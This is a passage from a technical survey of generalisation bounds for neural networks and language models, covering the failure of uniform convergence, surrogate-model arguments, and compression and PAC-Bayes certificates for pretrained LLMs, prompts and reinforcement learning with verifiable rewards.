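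Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example while keeping the labels gives a mirror-image sample. On this sample, the label times the output is about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier is wrong on every example. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the mirror-image sample is exactly as likely as the original.

For any typical sample, the classifier that training would have produced from its mirror image has an error rate of 0.004% on new data and 100% on the sample, so the uniform deviation is at least 0.9999. Leaving out unlikely datasets and keeping only a set $G$ does not help. If $G$ has probability at least three quarters, a random sample and its mirror image both lie in $G$ with probability at least one half. Each classifier has only one mirror-image dataset, but $G$ must be the same for all classifiers, and the mirror images together make up nearly all datasets.

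Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta \le 1/4$, the generalisation gap in this example is at most $\varepsilon$ while the tightest uniform bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided that $D$ is at least a constant times both $n\log(n/\delta)$ and $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is consistent with the uniform law, which applies to linear classifiers when $D$ is fixed. Their Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is then finite, so the deviation tends to zero as $n$ grows far beyond $D$, whereas in the theorem $D$ grows faster than $n$.

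The example also gives a lower bound on the number of brackets needed to cover these classifiers' losses. If $N$ brackets of size 0.1 covered them at $n = 1{,}000$, the one-scale bound would put the deviation below $0.1 + \sqrt{\log(8N)/2{,}000}$ with probability at least one half. The deviation is nearly 1, so $N$ must be more than $10^{700}$.

### Two-sided and one-sided bounds

The classifiers that make this deviation large have a training loss far above their expected loss. An error in that direction does no harm, as with Wald's theorem for parameter estimates. A one-sided bound on $P f - P_n f$ would be tiny here, since every classifier in the class has an expected loss near zero. For the same reason, the constant 0 is a good enough lower bracket endpoint for all the losses together, but using it requires already knowing that the classifiers generalise.

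Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but they add that existing techniques control both sides and are hard to make one-sided. They also don't rule out uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

### The same effect in a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter's second example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions and lie on two spheres centred at the origin, one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.1. They trained the network on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, in batches of 64, until it classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell about as fast as $n^{-0.5}$.

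To build a counterpart to the mirror image, they moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The resulting dataset has the same distribution as the training data, but the network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. In plots, the learned boundary bends around each training point so that the nearest point of the other class falls on the wrong side. Around random test points, the boundary usually lies between the spheres.

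From this they conjecture that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny, sample-dependent distortions. The distortions barely affect the error on new data but make the uniform deviation large. They prove the linear result and another for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. The evidence from the ReLU network comes from experiments on artificial data, so the conjecture remains open for deep networks in general.

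### A surrogate in a better class

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if we apply it to a different model. Let $\hat f$ be the loss of the trained model and $g$ the loss of a surrogate, which may also depend on the data. Then

$$P\hat f - P_n\hat f \;=\; (P\hat f - P g) + (P g - P_n g) + (P_n g - P_n \hat f).$$

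If the surrogates belong to a class with a small uniform deviation, the middle difference is small. The other two differences compare the trained model with the surrogate, the first on new data and the last on the training data, and need separate arguments.

In these examples the problem changes with the sample size, so Negrea and colleagues define a structural Glivenko-Cantelli property. A sequence of classes, each with its own distribution and sample size, has this property if the expected uniform deviation tends to zero along the sequence.

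One of their examples is a simple version of the mirror-image argument. The input is a string of $2d$ random bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than $d$ of them are 1. The antipode of a string has every bit reversed. The learned classifier is wrong only at the antipodes of its training points, and only where those antipodes are not training points themselves. It makes no training errors, and its error rate on new data is at most $n/2^{2d}$. But the antipodes of a random sample are as likely to be drawn as the sample itself, so the class fails the structural property. With 40 bits and 1,000 training examples, the error rate is at most one in a billion, and the expected uniform deviation is above 0.999999.

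For the surrogate, they discard the first $k$ bits of every training input and replace them with fresh random bits for each prediction. An antipode then causes an error only if the random bits match, which occurs with probability $2^{-k}$. The surrogate has nearly the same errors on training and new data as the original classifier, and its class has a small uniform deviation. With 40 bits, 1,000 examples and $k = 20$, their theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap of the original classifier by about 0.7%.

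Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more features than examples, where the fitted model passes through every noisy training point. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and colleagues had shown that the model's expected squared error can still approach the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest possible value. Their condition for this, which they call benign, requires the features to have very many directions of small variance that absorb the noise. Negrea and colleagues prove that no uniform bound over the fitted models can fall to $1.5\sigma^2$ or below in the limit.

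Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the model fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its class has the structural property if the benign condition holds and the signal stays bounded. The surrogate's own training error against the noisy labels is about $\sigma^2$, so the third difference accounts for the gap and does not vanish. They first claimed the result under weaker conditions and corrected it after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error.

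The two papers are compatible. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in some problems every two-sided uniform bound for the trained model is nearly vacuous, even though the model generalises. Negrea and colleagues prove that such bounds also fail in their own examples, but that a uniform law for a surrogate, combined with a separate comparison between the surrogate and the trained model, can still prove generalisation there. Their surrogates rely on knowing how the data are generated, for instance which part of a label is noise. Neither paper gives a numerical guarantee for a deep network on real data.

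### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Useful numbers became possible once researchers gave up treating all models in a class alike. Take a countable list of models and give each model $h$, with loss $f_h$ between 0 and 1, a weight $\pi(h)$ before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with failure probability $\pi(h)\,\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

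$$P f_h \;\le\; P_n f_h + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\pi(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad \text{for every } h.$$

Equal weights give the usual bound for a finite class. In a compression bound, the weights come from a code that assigns each model a string of bits, with no model's string being the beginning of another's. A model with a description of $C(h)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-C(h)}$, so $\log(1/\pi(h))$ is about $0.69\,C(h)$. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 100,000 data points, the description can be at most about 2,900 bits long, which is 0.003 bits per parameter for a million-parameter network.

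PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to models that draw their weights at random from a distribution $Q$, which training may choose. For a distribution $\Pi$ over models, fixed before seeing the data and called the prior, a standard version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,P f_h \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,P_n f_h + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

again for every $Q$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $Q$ always picks the same model $h$, the divergence equals $\log(1/\Pi(h))$, and the bound is a compression bound up to a logarithm.

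Both methods usually give guarantees for a modified network, either compressed or randomised. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that these changes work because they suppress the tiny distortions in the learned boundary. They also argue that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples, so these methods do not avoid the problem in principle.

### Pretrained language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for language model pretraining. The method trains a GPT-2-style model from scratch with SubLoRA, which restricts the weights to a small random subspace of low-rank changes so that they compress well. The guarantee treats each document as one data point. Because models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, the compression has to be extreme, and the certified model often writes ungrammatical text.

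*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) used tokens instead of documents as the data points. It bounds the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, so, like the token-level bound for maximum likelihood, it gives no guarantee for new documents.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token bound with a variance term, much as Bernstein's inequality sharpens Hoeffding's. They apply it to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, choosing checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Let $p$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of tokens, $b$ the number of bits that store each parameter after rounding, and $V$ the vocabulary size. The complexity is $\mathcal{C} \approx (p/n)\,b\log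 2$, and the expected loss of the rounded model exceeds the original's training loss by at most

$$\mathcal{C}\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\,\mathcal{C}} + (\text{extra training loss from rounding}),$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. The third term pays for mixing the predictions with the uniform distribution, which keeps the loss bounded.

For a typical model with three bits per parameter and 50,000 possible tokens, Finzi and colleagues bound the gap between expected and training loss at about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. The actual gap between training and test loss is very small. The bound improves as models and datasets grow together, because the loss varies less and rounding raises it less. The bound applies to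 the rounded model with mixed predictions.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the description further. A student model samples batches of text from its own distribution, using a known random seed. A teacher model, which trains on real data, selects one batch, and the student trains on it. The code records only which batch the teacher selected. Recording this takes about as many bits as the divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, so the description stays short as long as the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the starting model, the seed and the code can rebuild the student without the teacher.

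The description takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on a compute-optimal amount of data. Qiu and colleagues obtain the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters, tighter than rounding to four bits would give even if rounding did not increase the loss. As a rough guide, one bit per parameter with no rounding loss would reduce the 1.8 nats in the earlier example to about 0.7. The certificate covers the student, whose loss is slightly higher than the teacher's. Producing the code would take a very long search for suitable proposals, so Qiu and colleagues only calculate its length.

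### Certificates for the original model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use surrogate models to bound the error rate of an unmodified network. The network's error rate is at most the surrogate's guaranteed error rate plus the probability that their predictions differ. They bound this probability on data not used in training, which need no labels in the case of classification errors.

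They certified a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, measuring disagreement on roughly 10,000 held-out images for each. The table gives 99%-confidence bounds on the original network's error rate. Sample compression uses a surrogate that depends on only a few training points and certifies it by checking it on the others.

| Source of the guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
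| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Surrogate from model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate from PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate from sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Weight norms of the original network | $3 \times 10^8$% | $4 \times 10^{21}$% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Testing the surrogate on ordinary held-out data gives the best results and needs no measure of complexity. The results in the compression and PAC-Bayes rows also rely heavily on held-out data, because these surrogates first trained on 20% to 70% of the training set, and the bound then used the remainder. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate barely improved after that first stage. If the 10,000 images had labels, testing the original network on them would give bounds of about 0.7% and 6.5%. The method is therefore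 most useful when labels are scarce.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using about 500,000 labelled reviews and several times as many unlabelled ones. The loss they bound cannot exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, close to that maximum, and the measured loss was 0.010.

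Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also keep the original model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound counts the pools of features the model might need and adds the loss from replacing the layer's activity with its reconstruction.

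Using 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, and the measured loss with the reconstruction in place was 7.37. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for uniform guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. Identifying the GPT-2 pool from about 1,000 sequences instead of 6,250 raised the GPT-2 bound to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than uniform guessing.

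Much of the penalty comes from overcounting the possible feature pools. The GPT-2 pool contains 24,399 of 24,576 features, and the bound allows for about $e^{24{,}575}$ pools. There are only about $e^{1{,}046}$ ways to leave out 177 features, and using that count would cut the complexity penalty from 7.0 bits to about 1.4. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a smaller bound. The penalty would then be about 0.08 bits. They prefer their version because it relates the guarantee to the model's internal features, but it is still a test of a finished model on separate data and does not explain why training succeeded.

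### Prompts

Choosing a prompt for a fixed language model is also training, because a developer who tries many prompts on the same examples may overfit. The model's weights don't change, so the complexity is that of the prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) weights each prompt by the probability that a language model gives its text. Natural prompts therefore have lower complexity than strange ones, and a short description of the task lowers the complexity of relevant prompts further.

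Madras and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in the ETHOS dataset, with at most 160 examples per prompt. The best bound on the error rate, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt chosen for accuracy alone had a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%. When we insert their figures into their printed inequality, we get about 61% for the shorter prompt, so their calculation presumably differs in some detail. The best bound is only slightly below the 50% error rate of random guessing, and it applies to the unmodified model with the chosen prompt.

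### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give a compression bound for this kind of training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Because the model's answers are random, they write each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and random noise that does not depend on the model. The usual argument then applies to pairs of prompts and noise.

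One experiment starts from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and counts only the bits needed to describe the change to its weights. A teacher model first learns the task without restrictions. A student model then learns to imitate the teacher using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The description takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, depending on the task.

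For mathematics there were 456,285 training problems and the description had 7,726 bits. The main term of the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}726\,\log 2 + \dots}{2 \times 456{,}285}} \;\approx\; 0.077,$$

where the dots stand for small terms. Sampling a limited number of problems and answers raises the total penalty to about 0.11. For translating questions into database queries, the training set had 2.5 million examples. The guaranteed accuracy was 56% at 95% confidence, compared with a measured 64% for the student and 4% for the base model. Across the four tasks, which also included programming and general knowledge, the guarantee was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy.

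The certificate covers the rounded student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The proof also assumes the base model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. If some of these problems were in the model's pretraining data, the guarantee would not strictly apply.

### Weighted brackets

None of these certificates uses brackets of positive size. The compression bounds work with a list of exact models, each of which is a bracket of size zero. The idea of unequal weights carries over to brackets, however. Give each $L_1(P)$ bracket $[l_j, u_j]$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ a weight $\pi_j$, with endpoints between 0 and 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the lower endpoints gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in every bracket,

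$$P f \;\le\; P l_j + \varepsilon \;\le\; P_n l_j + \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/(\pi_j\delta))}{2n}} \;\le\; P_n f + \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/(\pi_j\delta))}{2n}}.$$

This bound would cover the original network if a short description identified a narrow bracket containing its loss. It is difficult to prove that the bracket contains the loss at every possible input, because rounding a network's weights to a few bits may change its outputs very little on typical inputs and a great deal on unusual ones. Compression bounds avoid this problem by certifying the rounded network instead of the original. Bazinet and colleagues avoid it by measuring the difference between two particular models on new data instead of bounding the size of a bracket.
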